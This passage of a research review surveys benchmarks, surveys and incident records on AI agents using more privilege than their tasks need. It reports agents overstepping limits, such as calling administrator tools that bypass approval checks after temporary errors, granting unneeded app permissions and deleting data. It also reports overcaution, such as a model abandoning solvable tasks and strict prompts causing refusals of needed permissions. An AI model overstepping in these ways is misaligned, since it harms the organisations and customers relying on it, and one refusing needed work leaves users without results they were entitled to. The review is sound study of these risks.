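The most direct test is ToolPrivBench, a set of 544 simulated scenarios that Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) introduced in *When Lower Privileges Suffice*. Each scenario gives an agent a task and six tools, any of which could complete the task alone. Three are standard tools, and the other three carry higher privilege, for example because they use administrator rights, skip approval checks or affect more records than necessary. In one scenario, the user asks the agent to change an employee's manager in the company's records. The standard tools use the normal personnel workflow, which validates and logs the change. One of the high-privilege tools writes directly to the employee database, and another uses master credentials to update every company directory at once.

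Using a stronger tool would be reasonable if the standard ones couldn't do the job, so Yang and colleagues had two language models judge whether each tool was sufficient. Human reviewers then discarded doubtful scenarios. The tool descriptions avoid words such as "dangerous" and "recommended", so the agent has to infer how much privilege a tool carries from what the tool does.

The agent has up to five turns. The first call to each standard tool fails with a temporary error, such as a notice that a service is down for maintenance, and a second call to the same tool succeeds. High-privilege tools work on the first call. The main measure is the share of scenarios in which the agent uses a high-privilege tool before trying every standard tool.

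Six of the eleven models exceeded 30% on this measure. Qwen3-8B, a small model that anyone can download, reached 64.9%. Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%. Qwen3.5-397B has about fifty times as many parameters as Qwen3-8B but reached 33.3%, so size alone didn't prevent the problem. Most models were more likely to use administrator rights or bypass a check than to change more accounts or systems than the user had asked for.

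### What a temporary failure does

GPT-5.2 chose a high-privilege tool in 53 scenarios. It did so immediately in only 5, after trying one standard tool in 13, and after trying two in 35. In the other 48 scenarios, the model started with an appropriate tool and moved to a more powerful one after an error.

The smaller Qwen3-4B did the same when asked to enrol a student in a biology course. The standard tool returned an error and a request to try again. Instead of retrying, the agent called an administrator's tool that forced the enrolment through, bypassing the course's rules.

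In *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) measured how much over-privileged tool selection depends on tool failures. They reran all 544 scenarios on eight models and gave the three smallest a second version in which every tool worked the first time. Qwen3-8B used a high-privilege tool in 8.1% of scenarios without failures. When tools failed, it used one before trying all the standard tools in 56.6% of scenarios. The corresponding figures for Qwen3-30B-A3B were 6.1% and 63.4%.

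For these two models, the defence of broad access holds fairly well when nothing goes wrong. In ToolPrivBench, every standard tool fails at first, so its rates probably overstate how often an agent would use excess privilege in routine work. But organisations limit permissions largely to prevent harm when something does go wrong. The PocketOS agent, for example, looked for a token only after a credential mismatch interrupted its task.

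ToolPrivBench is lenient in another respect. It stops counting high-privilege tool use once the agent has tried all three standard tools, even though a second call to any of them would have worked. Parkinson and colleagues also counted every scenario in which the agent used a high-privilege tool at any point.

| Model | Original result | Rerun, same measure | Rerun, high-privilege tool used at any point |
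|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 64.9% | 56.6% | 70.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55.9% | 12.9% | 12.9% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 33.3% | 38.4% | 77.2% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 31.8% | 18.6% | 62.9% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 21.0% | 18.0% | 87.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 9.7% | 5.7% | 16.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.6% | 1.5% | 7.9% |

Kimi K2.5 looks fairly restrained at 18.0%, but it eventually used a high-privilege tool in almost nine out of ten scenarios, usually after trying the standard tools first. Whether that counts as misuse is partly a matter of judgment. An engineer might reasonably use an administrator's tool in an emergency after all three usual tools had failed, but recording an employee's new manager is not an emergency, and the errors were plainly temporary.

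The two results for Llama-3.1-8B are far apart, and the rerun doesn't establish why. The two groups ran the models with different software and tool orders. In the rerun, Llama often responded to an error by calling a tool that didn't exist, so its low rate is partly due to these invalid calls. A model's rate in one set-up may therefore be a poor predictor of its rate in another.

### Telling the agent to hold back

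Parkinson and colleagues tested two simple remedies. The first was an instruction, written by Yang and colleagues, to use the minimum necessary permissions and to retry or try other tools at the same privilege level before moving to a higher one. The second was a label on every tool giving its type of access (read, write or administer) and a privilege cost from 1 to 10. In the scenario about the employee's manager, the standard tools were rated 3 or 4 and the high-privilege ones 8 or 9. As a control, the labels in some runs gave each tool's typical response time instead. The agent could still use any of the tools.

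The table gives the results for Qwen3.5-397B. Using the two remedies together increased the share of tasks completed without a high-privilege tool more for this model than for any other tested.

| What the agent was shown | Used a high-privilege tool before trying all standard ones | Used one at any point | Completed the task without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 38.4% | 77.2% | 18.8% |
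| Response times | 42.5% | 78.7% | 19.5% |
| Privilege labels | 19.1% | 73.0% | 21.5% |
| Instruction | 9.9% | 53.5% | 39.5% |
| Labels and instruction | 2.9% | 39.3% | 51.1% |

The labels halved the benchmark's own measure but hardly changed whether the agent eventually used a high-privilege tool. It usually tried every standard tool once and then switched to a high-privilege one. The instruction had a larger effect, probably because it told the agent to retry, and only retrying solves these scenarios. With both the labels and the instruction, the agent still used a high-privilege tool in about two out of five scenarios.

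The labels were also better than most organisations could expect to produce, because their costs separated the two kinds of tool perfectly in every scenario. When the researchers replaced 30% of the costs with random numbers, two small models still benefited. This suggests that imperfect labels can still help, but also that an agent may follow a wrong one.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 rarely used more privilege than a task needed, even without the instruction. In most scenarios it tried each standard tool once, reported the errors and stopped, often adding that it had deliberately not used the high-privilege tools. It completed only 19.9% of the tasks, or 32.0% with the instruction, though it could have made the change the user asked for by repeating a single call. Some of its low rate of excess privilege use comes from giving up early, so a team comparing models on restraint should also compare how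 much work they finish.

### Training for restraint

Ordinary safety training doesn't seem to teach this kind of restraint. Yang and colleagues applied AgentAlign, a method that trains agents to refuse harmful requests, to two small models. On a separate test of harmful behaviour, Ministral-8B's score fell from 67.4% to 10.5% and Qwen2.5-7B's from 41.9% to 6.7%. On ToolPrivBench, Ministral improved only from 68.8% to 62.5%, and Qwen2.5 got worse, from 50.4% to 60.7%. The requests in ToolPrivBench are harmless, so training a model to refuse harmful ones doesn't teach it to handle them differently.

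Training models to prefer lower-privilege tools works better. Yang and colleagues first showed models examples of an agent comparing tools by privilege, then rewarded them for finishing with standard tools and penalised them for switching to higher-privilege tools too soon. Qwen3-8B's rate fell from 64.9% to 27.0%, and its general knowledge and mathematics scores changed little. But the training scenarios followed the same design as the test, including standard tools that fail once and then work. The models may have partly learned to expect a second call to succeed, which doesn't always happen outside the simulation.

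*Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (Tu and Tu, 2026) gives a reason to doubt how far such training carries over. The researchers trained a small model on 1,500 tasks that involved running real commands in a closed environment. On 500 other tasks in the same environment, the share of runs in which the model finished the job but exceeded the authority it needed fell from 4.56% to 0.79%. On ToolPrivBench, the same training made no measurable difference, with a rate of 45.2% before and 45.0% after. The rate fell to 38.1% only after another 400 training tasks, half of them modelled on ToolPrivBench, and to 26.7% when the researchers also added a least-privilege instruction. A company that trains an agent on its own systems could get excellent results there that don't hold when it connects a new tool.

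### Agents that answer permission requests

In ToolPrivBench, someone else has already granted the permissions. Agents also grant permissions themselves, for instance when an agent operating a phone accepts a pop-up request for an app to use the microphone. The app keeps that permission after the agent's task ends, until someone revokes it.

*"Allow" to Achieve, Over-Privileged Inadvertently* (2026) describes an experiment with four models on 67 tasks in five Android apps. At the third step of each task, the researchers inserted a pop-up requesting one of four levels of permission, from necessary to excessively risky, for a total of 1,072 trials. For example, while the agent set a morning alarm, the Clock app might ask to send notifications, which an alarm needs, or to use the microphone to let the user stop alarms by voice. The researchers expected the agent to allow notifications and to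 either deny microphone access or leave that decision to the user.

Gemini 3 Flash granted every permission that the task needed, but also 69.2% of those it didn't. GPT-5 was more cautious, granting 25.6% of the unneeded permissions and only 67.6% of the needed ones. With a one-line reminder to check whether the task required the permission, Gemini granted only 22.7% of the unneeded permissions and 94.0% of the needed ones. The same reminder reduced GPT-5's grants to 2.6% of the unneeded permissions, but also to 34.9% of the needed ones. A longer prompt that walked the agent through the decision nearly eliminated unneeded grants in all four models, but it also made them refuse many needed permissions. GPT-5 granted only 16.2% of the needed ones.

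The agents also gave too much weight to whether the app requesting a permission matched the task. During a calendar task, they granted a permission in 26 of 32 trials when the pop-up named the Calendar app, and in none of 32 when an otherwise identical pop-up named a music app. A general preference for built-in apps doesn't explain this, because during a music task they granted Calendar's requests slightly less often than the music app's. In another comparison, only the task changed. The pop-up said Calendar needed the user's contacts to share playlists, an odd request for a calendar app. The four models together allowed this in 6 of 41 trials during a music task and in 43 of 56 during a calendar task. An app may therefore get a permission it doesn't need if it makes the request during a related task.

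The study used artificial pop-ups, and some of its labels are debatable. The researchers scored letting a contacts app read the calendar as a mistake, but some users would be happy to allow this so the app can show birthdays. Three outside experts mostly agreed with the researchers' labels, but they couldn't know what a particular user would have wanted. Refusing a needed permission is a clearer error, and the prompts that produced the fewest unneeded grants also produced the most such refusals.

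### Agents that write their own limits

An organisation might ask a model to write a narrow access policy before a task starts, rather than rely on the agent's restraint during it. Yan, Weng and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do Coding Agents Understand Least-Privilege Authorization?* They gave models 120 realistic terminal tasks and asked which files the agent should be able to read, change or run in each. They then checked whether an agent could complete the task under that policy and whether an attack could succeed.

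The models often wrote policies that left out files the task needed and also allowed access to sensitive files it didn't need. Making the policies stricter or looser overall would therefore not have fixed them. Letting a model reason for longer didn't help either, and made it repeat the same kind of mistake more consistently. Some models settled on policies that allowed the task to be completed but exposed too much, while others settled on policies too strict for the task to work.

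Splitting the work into two steps did help. The model first simulated the task and listed everything it might need, then challenged each entry. This made attacks less successful against every model tested and, for models that had been too strict, raised success on tasks involving sensitive files by up to 15.8%.

Written access rules can be wrong even when a person has already decided what they should allow. *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (2026) examines models that translate a stated policy into code. When asked to do this in one step, a model left out the ownership condition in 60% of the policies that had one, and the record-status condition in 44%. A rule meant for "the assigned nurse", for example, can become a rule for every nurse. The code still runs without errors, so nobody may notice the mistake until the wrong person opens a record.

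### Newer models and vaguer requests

Newer models still often choose more privilege than a task needs, although GPT-5.2 and Claude did much better in ToolPrivBench than the small Qwen models. All eleven models in that benchmark now have successors, and *FORTIS* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested some newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. In its first part, the model has to choose one of 20 "skills", which are packaged instructions for a kind of work such as handling email. The ten models failed on 35.5% to 52.7% of requests, nearly always by picking a skill with more privilege than necessary. Claude Opus 4.7 did best and GPT-5.4 did worst, behind its own smaller version.

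The models failed in 3.3% to 16.7% of cases when it was fairly clear how much authority a task needed, but in 75.3% to 87.3% when the wording of the request suggested a wider scope than the task required. Some of these failures may be fair readings of a vague request, but real users often write vague requests.

The second part of FORTIS gave the models a skill, with its limits written out, and asked which tools they would use. Failure rates ran from 45.2% to 66.6%, but this part is less convincing. It treats any tool outside the reference answer as excess privilege, even if it is no more powerful than the others. By subtraction, about a quarter of Claude Opus 4.7's answers had too little privilege, but the failure rate leaves these out, and Li and colleagues conclude that the models always err toward more. The models named tools but never ran them, so they had no errors to react to.

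Working coding agents don't seem to do much better when their instructions are incomplete. Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, tested five combinations of model and agent, using Claude Code, Codex and OpenCode. In 55.8% to 67.8% of runs, the agent crossed at least one boundary on what it should have done. Signs that an action could cause wide damage barely made the agents less likely to take it. The tasks were vague by design, so the rates are weak evidence of how agents behave on well-specified work.

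A model's stated judgment doesn't reliably show how it will act. *DelegationBench* (2026), a test of when agents should ask before acting, cites earlier research by Tang and colleagues in which agents recognised a command as dangerous when asked directly but still took risky actions during a task.

### How much weight restraint can carry

None of these experiments measures how often agents misuse excess permissions in real companies. The tools in ToolPrivBench are simulated, and a model might be more careful with a real payroll system, or less careful during a long task with hundreds of steps. In real work, an agent also seldom has three weaker tools that are all known to be sufficient. It often has one narrow tool that might be enough and one broad tool that certainly is, which makes the broad one easier to justify.

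The experiments are still a strong reason to test whether an agent uses more privilege than it needs, rather than assume it won't. Claude Sonnet 4.6 used excess privilege in 2.6% of ToolPrivBench's scenarios but chose an over-privileged skill in 40.3% of the requests in FORTIS. A team that had seen only the first figure would have badly underestimated the problem on the second kind of task. A useful test would use the team's own tools, make some of them fail, and include requests as vague as the ones its users write.

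Even a low rate of excess privilege use leaves a risk that depends on how much the agent does and what it can reach. At a rate of 2.6%, an agent that ran into similar failures in 1,000 tasks would use excess privilege about 26 times. A team might accept that if the worst any available tool can do is resend an email, but an agent with a tool that can delete the customer database needs a limit outside the model, because any one of those 26 uses could delete it.

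## Surveys: how common these practices are and whether they raise risk

Most of the evidence on how many organisations give AI agents excess access comes from surveys of security and IT staff, since experiments can show only what an agent does with that access. Companies that sell security products for AI paid for most of these surveys.

### Shared accounts and borrowed identities

In January 2026 the Cloud Security Alliance surveyed 228 IT and security professionals online about how their organisations identify AI agents. Aembit, which sells access management for agents, paid for the survey and co-wrote the questionnaire. Baron (2026), writing for the Alliance, reports that 43% of respondents said agents acted through a shared or generic service account, and 31% said agents acted under a human user's identity. The most common answer, at 52%, was an application or workload identity, which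 belongs to a piece of software. Only 36% said they gave an agent its own identity, and 12% weren't sure.

These answers add up to 174% because respondents could choose more than one. So 43% is the share of organisations where at least some agents use a shared account, and the share of agents that do so could be much smaller. When respondents were asked separately what typically determines an agent's access, only 11% named a shared account, while 23% named the permissions of the person making the request and 18% named the agent's own permissions.

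Surveys with different wording also find that sharing is common. VentureBeat's *The agent security gap*, based on the technology news site's June 2026 survey, reports that agents share some credentials at 74 of 107 companies (69%). That figure is higher partly because it includes shared API keys and borrowed human accounts. Cloud Security Alliance's *Securing Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), commissioned by the identity company Strata, lists static API keys, passwords and shared service accounts among the most common ways for agents to sign in.

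Persistent access is common too. Help Net Security's *Your AI agents can reach data no one approved* (2026) describes a 1Password survey of 1,000 security and engineering staff at large US firms, in which 40% of developers said they gave agents persistent access to systems and secrets. 1Password sells tools for managing passwords and other secrets.

Baron's summary states that 68% of organisations cannot clearly distinguish between human and agent activity, a widely repeated figure that may overstate the problem. The 68% includes everyone who did not answer "very clearly", so it probably includes people who can usually tell the two apart. In the same survey, 69% agreed that they could trace an agent's actions back to whoever or whatever had started them. ITPro's *AI agents have a mind of their own* repeated the 68% but described it as the share of organisations that "can't accurately identify"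 agent activity.

Responsibility for agents' access is spread across several teams. When Baron's team asked who mainly decides how agents sign in and what they can reach, 28% of respondents named security, 21% development or engineering, and 19% IT. Only 9% named the identity team, and another 9% said there was no clear owner, in which case it may be nobody's job to reduce access that is too broad.

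### Whether agents have more access than they need

In the Aembit survey, 74% agreed that agents often receive more access than their tasks require, though only 21% agreed strongly and 53% agreed "somewhat". But 57% were also moderately or very confident that their own agents had clearly defined identities and appropriately scoped access, so at least 31% gave both answers. They may have thought excess access was mainly a problem at other companies, or agreed with a plausible statement without checking it. The survey shows that the opinion is widespread, but not how many agents have too much access.

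Another survey found nearly the opposite opinion. Cequence Security's *New Cequence & EMA Research* (2026) reports that 94% of IT and security leaders were confident that their agents did not have more access than they needed. Yet only 33% said they gave agents least-privilege access, so at least 61% were confident without taking the step that would justify it. According to IT Brew's *Most organizations have agents acting outside of intended scope*, the survey covered 202 people at organisations deploying or evaluating agents, about half of whom were "very confident". Cequence sells protection for agents, so it benefits from showing a gap between confidence and practice. Still, the 33% is more informative than either survey's opinion figures because it describes what organisations do.

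Answers also change when the question is more specific. In a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers, reported in *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026), 84% said they could see how AI systems access data, but only 49% said they could see and audit every action an agent takes.

### Where Teleport's "4.5x" comes from

Teleport (2026) said in a February press release that companies whose AI systems have excessive permissions experience "4.5x more security incidents" than those that enforce least privilege. Teleport, which sells identity and access controls for infrastructure, commissioned Eleven Market Research to interview 205 infrastructure and security leaders by telephone in December 2025.

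According to Teleport's *The 2026 Infrastructure Identity Survey* (2026), 76% of organisations with over-privileged AI reported an incident, compared with 17% of those with least-privileged AI. The first group was about 4.5 times as likely to report any incident. These figures don't show how many incidents either group had, because a company with one incident counts the same as a company with fifty.

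Teleport describes the over-privileged group as organisations whose AI has more access than it needs, but the only question it published about access was whether the AI had more than a human would get for the same work. Among respondents, 19% answered "significantly more" and 51% "slightly more". An AI can have more access than a person without having too much, since a program that checks thousands of servers overnight may need more than any one engineer. Conversely, an agent with exactly its engineer's permissions, as Kiro reportedly had, would not have counted as over-privileged, even if it needed fewer.

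Teleport doesn't define an incident either. It reports that 35% of organisations had a confirmed AI-related incident and another 24% suspected one but couldn't prove it, for a total of 59%. The 76% and 17% incident rates almost certainly include suspected incidents, although Teleport doesn't specify this. It also doesn't give the sizes of the two groups, but if the over-privileged group was the 70% who reported giving AI more access than a human, the overall rate would be 0.70 × 76% + 0.30 × 17%, or about 58%. This is close to the 59% total and far from the 35% for confirmed incidents alone.

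The same estimate gives groups of about 143 and 62 organisations, so the 17% would be only ten or eleven organisations in the smaller group. With groups this small, the true ratio could be anywhere between about 2.6 and 7.8, even if the sample were random. The gap is too large to be explained by chance, but the groups are too small to support a figure as precise as 4.5.

### What else could produce the gap

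Incidents may have influenced the answers about access. After an incident, a company investigates what its agent could reach and often finds that the agent had too much access. A company that gave its agent the same permissions but had no incident may never have checked, so its security chief can say in good faith that the access is appropriate.

Better detection could have a similar effect, since a company that logs its agents' actions is likely to notice both excessive permissions and small incidents, while a company without logs may report neither. But detection could also hide part of a real effect, because companies that limit access carefully probably also monitor their agents more closely and report incidents that others miss.

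Company size matters because larger companies tend to run more agents in more systems. If every agent had a 2% chance of causing an incident in a year, whatever its permissions, a company with 9 agents would have about a 17% chance of at least one incident, and a company with 71 agents would have about a 76% chance. These match the incident rates of Teleport's two groups, even though access makes no difference in this example. The two groups probably didn't differ that much in the number of agents they ran, but Teleport published no comparison between companies of similar size. It also didn't compare companies within one industry, although the incident rate was 84% in financial services and 44% in manufacturing.

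Self-reporting may also help explain the link between excessive access and incidents, because the same person answered both questions in one interview. Someone who worries about AI is more likely to call its access excessive and to suspect AI after an unexplained failure. About two in five of the incidents Teleport counted were only suspected.

Teleport also found that 72% of organisations that were confident in their AI deployment had an incident, compared with 33% of the rest. This is probably because confident companies use AI more, which gives it more chances to go wrong, rather than because confidence itself causes incidents. Confident companies may also give AI more access, in which case heavier use would explain part of the 76% as well. Teleport doesn't claim a cause for the confidence gap, which it presents "regardless of the causal mechanism". But it calls the access gap the reader's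 "highest-ROI intervention", as if restricting access would certainly lower the incident rate.

The gap in VentureBeat's survey is smaller but in the same direction. Of the 74 companies with some credential sharing, 47 (63.5%) reported an incident or near-miss, compared with 9 of the 22 (40.9%) where every agent had its own scoped identity. The 23-point difference falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance, and it would have been 9 points if three more of the 22 companies had been affected. VentureBeat acknowledges that this is an association, not proof of cause.

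*92% of companies hit by AI security breaches lacked basic access controls* (Joos, 2026) describes IBM's annual study of 602 companies. The 92% refers only to companies that had an AI-related incident, and there is no comparison group. If about 92% of the unaffected companies also lacked proper controls, the figure would not be evidence that missing controls raise risk.

Broad access makes some incidents possible, as it did at PocketOS, but the surveys don't show how much narrowing access would reduce a typical company's incident rate. To find out, researchers would need to record agents' access before any incident and then follow comparable companies over time. In Help Net Security's *AI went from assistant to autonomous actor and security never caught up* (2026), Sanmi Koyejo of Stanford's Trustworthy AI Research Lab acknowledged that there were not yet any large long-term studies comparing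 incident rates under different security frameworks, because the field was too young.

### Why incident rates range from 47% to 98%

Two Cloud Security Alliance surveys found different incident rates. *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026) reports 47%, based on 445 responses collected in September and November 2025. *82% of Enterprises Have Unknown AI Agents in Their Environments* (2026) reports 65%, based on 418 responses collected in January 2026. Both surveyed IT and security professionals. Zenity financed the first survey and Token Security the second. Both companies sell security for agents, and each helped write the questionnaire for the survey it financed.

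The difference is too large to be sampling error, and incidents probably didn't become that much more common within a few months. Part of the difference may come from what each survey counted. Token Security's *65 Percent of Enterprises Have Already Experienced AI Agent Security Incidents* (2026) describes the 65% as covering "an AI agent or autonomous workflow", which could include automation that isn't an agent.

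Other surveys used even broader definitions. IT Brew's *54% of cybersecurity and IT pros faced ‘AI-related security incident’* reports on a Check Point survey that counted employees' unauthorised use of AI and attackers' use of AI to write phishing messages. Help Net Security's *Most companies count AI agents as insiders* (2026) describes a survey in which the security company Trellix asked 600 security chiefs about insider incidents, which cover employees as well as software.

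| Survey or sponsor | Respondents | What counted | Share of organisations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud Security Alliance and Zenity | 445 | A security incident involving an agent | 47% |
| Salt Labs, reported by ITPro | Over 380 | An unintended or unauthorised action by an agent, confirmed or suspected | 49.8% |
| VentureBeat | 107 | An agent security incident or a near-miss | 54% |
| Check Point, reported by IT Brew | 1,042 | Any AI-related incident, including AI-written phishing | 54% |
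| Teleport | 205 | An AI-related incident, confirmed or suspected | 59% |
| Cloud Security Alliance and Token Security | 418 | An incident involving an agent or autonomous workflow | 65% |
| Cequence Security | 202 | An agent's action outside its intended scope, including near-misses | 65% |
| Survey reported by Zorz | 1,100 | An AI-related security issue or warning sign | About 75% |
| Trellix, reported by Help Net Security | 600 | An insider incident with any link to an agent or other autonomous system | 95% |

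In Economist Enterprise's *AI agents are breaking things and organisations know it* (2026), an even higher 98% of organisations reported a "disruptive agent-related incident". The data-security company Rubrik supported the research.

Three of the surveys report confirmed or harmful incidents separately, and those rates are much lower. VentureBeat's 54% combines 18% with a confirmed incident and 36% with a near-miss. Cequence's 65% combines 29% with measurable business impact and 36% with a near-miss. Teleport's confirmed rate is 35%. These figures still depend on respondents' judgment, but they suggest that roughly a fifth to a third of the surveyed organisations had a confirmed or harmful incident.

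In Cequence's survey, more than half of the organisations that reported an out-of-scope action had caught it before it did damage. In the Token Security survey, about 270 organisations (65% of 418) reported an incident, and none reported one without material business impact. These results are hard to reconcile. Respondents to the Token survey may have remembered only serious incidents, or the questionnaire may have led them to choose some kind of impact.

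The size of the companies surveyed also matters. VentureBeat found a rate of 49% at companies with up to 1,000 employees and 63% at larger ones. All the companies in the Trellix survey had more than 1,000 employees, which may explain part of its 95%. Help Net Security notes that the 95% figure doesn't measure how many incidents were serious. On average, respondents attributed 28% of insider incidents to AI or other autonomous systems, 43% to careless people and 29% to deliberate abuse.

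Poor visibility into incidents could make the reported rates too high or too low. In Check Point's survey, 24% of respondents couldn't confirm whether they had had an incident, so the true rate could be well above the reported 54%, even under the same definition.

The reported share of organisations whose agents exceed their permissions also depends on wording. The Alliance's press release for the Zenity survey states that 53% of organisations "have had AI agents exceed their intended permissions". Cloud Security Alliance's *Enterprise AI Security Starts with AI Agents* (2026) shows that these are the organisations where it happened "occasionally or sometimes". Only 8% answered "never", and Zenity's chief executive concluded that violations were "routine for 9 in 10 organizations", which counts everyone who didn't answer "never" as having a routine problem.

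### Cyera's 188 cases

A collection of real incidents avoids some of these problems, because a reader can check what happened in each. In May 2026 the data-security company Cyera published one, *Agent-Inflicted Damage*. For it, Halamish and Tokarev (2026) gathered 7,246 public records dating from September 2023 to May 2026, from sources including the AI Incident Database, OECD trackers, security news and online discussions of production failures. They used a series of prompts to Claude Opus 4.7 to clean the records, pick out the relevant ones and group them, and then reviewed the results by hand.

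This left 344 cases relevant to businesses. In 188 of them, an autonomous AI system directly harmed an organisation without an outside attacker. The most common harm was deletion, with 65 incidents, mostly involving coding agents. The collection is good evidence that failures like the one at PocketOS have happened many times.

Halamish and Tokarev's collection of incidents is less reliable as a count. Its three main categories contain 59, 22 and 137 incidents, or 218 in total, and they don't explain how this relates to the figures of 188 and 344. Some of their examples also stretch the definition of damage by an agent inside a business. One is a retailer's chatbot whose customer records were in a publicly accessible database, and another is a group of robotaxis that stopped and stranded their passengers.

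The collection also repeats errors from its sources. Halamish and Tokarev write that PocketOS permanently lost some recent data, although Railway restored it. They also attribute two AWS outages to AI tools without mentioning that Amazon disputes this.

The cases also can't show how often agents cause damage, because nobody knows how many agents were running or how many tasks they completed safely. Halamish and Tokarev found only 27 public cases from January to November 2025 and a sharp rise from December. They link the rise to wider use of coding agents, which is plausible, but people may also have become more likely to report such failures. Halamish and Tokarev believe that many cases never become public, especially leaked secrets and quietly reversed permission changes. Dramatic deletions are therefore probably overrepresented among public cases.

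The cases don't measure the effect of excess access either. To measure it, Cyera would have needed to know what each agent was allowed to do, what its task required, and how often agents with narrower permissions failed. Its 59 incidents in the access-control category range from systems deployed without any limits to agents that bypassed the limits they had. Narrower permissions might have prevented the first kind, but preventing the second also requires stopping agents from bypassing their limits.

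### Opinion and measurement

Comparing the permissions an organisation has granted with those it uses measures excess access without relying on opinion. In 2022, researchers examined about 447,000 GitHub workflows (automated jobs that run on a code repository) and classed 99.8% as over-privileged. In 2023, Microsoft reported that accounts on cloud platforms used about 1% of the permissions they held. Both figures show far more excess access than most survey respondents report for their own agents, but they cover ordinary automation and cloud accounts rather than AI agents specifically.

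Some of the newer data on agents are measurements, but not of permissions. According to ITPro, Salt Labs detected infrastructure for MCP in 22% of its customers' environments in August 2026, up from 16.7% in January. These figures don't show what the customers' tool servers could reach or how much of that access the agents used. 1Password's finding that agents touched roughly twice as much data as anyone had approved is based on survey responses, not measurement.

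Even a good measurement of unused permissions would need careful interpretation. The coding assistant in Parkinson and colleagues' GitHub example needed only about 0.1% of the access it had, but that percentage depends heavily on how finely the service divides its permissions. Some unused permissions also serve a purpose, such as restoring a backup after a failure.

Even the permissions an agent uses may be unnecessary. In ToolPrivBench, Kimi K2.5 used high-privilege tools in most scenarios, although no task required them. A usage log would record those privileges as used, so a company that removed only unused privileges would leave them in place.

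## Why organisations keep granting too much

Most organisations already have a policy against giving agents unnecessary access. In the survey by Cequence Security and the research firm EMA, far more IT and security leaders were confident about their agents' access than enforced least privilege. Cequence quotes EMA's Christopher Steffen as saying that the gap lies between what organisations write down and what they enforce, and "isn't a lack of awareness". Enforcement may fail because the people who grant access have little reason to narrow it, don't know what the agent needs, or have tools that make narrow access hard to set up. These causes often occur together but need different remedies.

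### Missing permissions cause complaints, excess ones don't

When an agent lacks a permission, its task stops and somebody has to deal with it, but an unnecessary permission can go years without causing a problem. Shen, Shan and Zhou point out in *Multiview* that users tell administrators when the system denies a request, but rarely notice or complain about excessive permissions. An administrator who acts only on complaints will therefore keep adding permissions and seldom remove any.

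Xu and colleagues (2017), in *How do system administrators resolve access-denied issues in the real world?*, studied what administrators do when software refuses someone who should have access. They collected real cases, many from online forums and mailing lists. *From Paranoia to Compliance*, by Busch, Klostermeyer and colleagues, gives the number of cases as 486. *Improving Logging to Reduce Permission Over-Granting Mistakes*, by Shen, Shan and Zhou, reports that administrators resolved 38.1% of the problems by granting too much access, which created new security weaknesses. That would be about 185 cases if the percentage covers all 486.

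Many of these mistakes came from trial and error. An administrator changes a setting, tries again, and stops when the error goes away. Xu and colleagues argue that administrators work this way largely because the software doesn't show them what went wrong. Shen and colleagues describe a case in which a user couldn't download a file and the server's log recorded only "Permission Denied". The cause was a single setting that blocked certain files, but the administrator guessed at several fixes, some of which opened the server to attackers.

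Shen and colleagues examined five widely used server programs and found that, depending on the program, 14.1% to 64.7% of the points where it could deny access produced no log message under the default settings. Many of the existing messages left out important information. For example, the database PostgreSQL has 12 kinds of privilege, but its standard message includes only the table's name. An administrator who doesn't know which privilege is missing may well grant all 12.

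The 38.1% probably overstates how often administrators make this mistake. People ask for help on forums when a problem is hard, and they may get bad advice there. In one discussion about the Apache web server, the answer with the most votes was to turn off the server's access control. The cases also predate AI agents and involve people fixing access for other people.

A more serious objection is that uninformative feedback may matter more than lopsided feedback. Shen and colleagues built a tool that adds missing details to error messages and tested it with 32 administrators on six real problems. With the original messages, the administrators' fixes granted too much access 27 times. With the improved messages, this happened once, and diagnosis took 64.2% less time. A second tool, which lists possible fixes and shows what each would allow, reduced the share of insecure fixes from 44.0% to 2.0%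 among 20 participants. The tools changed the participants' information but not their incentives. The researchers were testing their own tools, but both effects are very large.

Agents probably create more opportunities for this mistake, because they try a wider range of actions than a fixed program and so are denied access more often. Some of the systems they use return helpful errors, such as the Model Context Protocol's "insufficient scope" error, which gives the kind of detail Shen and colleagues found useful. But the database or mail provider behind the tool server may still deny a request without explaining why.

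Better messages don't help with permissions that are already too broad, because those permissions don't produce any. Removing them is also risky. Help Net Security's *40% of organizations struggle to retrace AI agents’ actions* (2026), which reports on a Palo Alto Networks survey, notes that revoking a credential can disrupt services that depend on it. Anyone who removes permissions from an old role may cause an outage the same day and be blamed for it, while leaving the role alone causes no immediate problem.

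### Who does the work and who bears the loss

The engineers who set up an agent spend the time needed to narrow its access, but if the agent later deletes a database, much of the loss falls on other departments, the company as a whole or its customers. Suppose narrowing the agent's access costs *c* and reduces the chance of a loss *L* by *p*, and the team would bear a share *s* of that loss. A team that considers only its own costs will grant broad access when

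*c* > *s* × *p* × *L*.

For the organisation as a whole, broad access is cheaper only when *c* > *p* × *L*. The smaller the team's share, the more often the two rules lead to different choices.

In this invented example, narrowing an agent's access costs $720 in engineering time and removes a 1% chance of losing $500,000. The team bears a tenth of any loss.

| | Team | Whole organisation |
|---|---|---|
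| Cost of narrowing | $720 | $720 |
| Expected loss avoided | $500 | $5,000 |
| Net result of narrowing | Loses $220 | Gains $4,280 |

The team saves $220 by granting broad access, but the organisation would have gained $4,280 if the team had narrowed it. This can happen even when nobody is careless. The team would narrow the access if it bore more than 14.4% of the loss, or if doing so cost less than $500.

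Some evidence suggests that the people who answer for incidents are not the people who grant the access. Help Net Security reports that 92% of the 600 security chiefs in the Trellix survey said their accountability for insider incidents had grown in the past year, and 69% worried about their own liability. Yet at most organisations in the Aembit survey, security was not the team that mainly decided agents' access. These are different surveys, though, and Trellix didn't ask the teams deploying agents whether they worried too.

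Sometimes most of the loss falls outside the organisation. The thieves who used Drift's tokens took data from Drift's customers, so Salesloft bore only part of the damage. In such cases, a company would spend too little on narrowing access even if it charged each team for all the losses that team caused the company.

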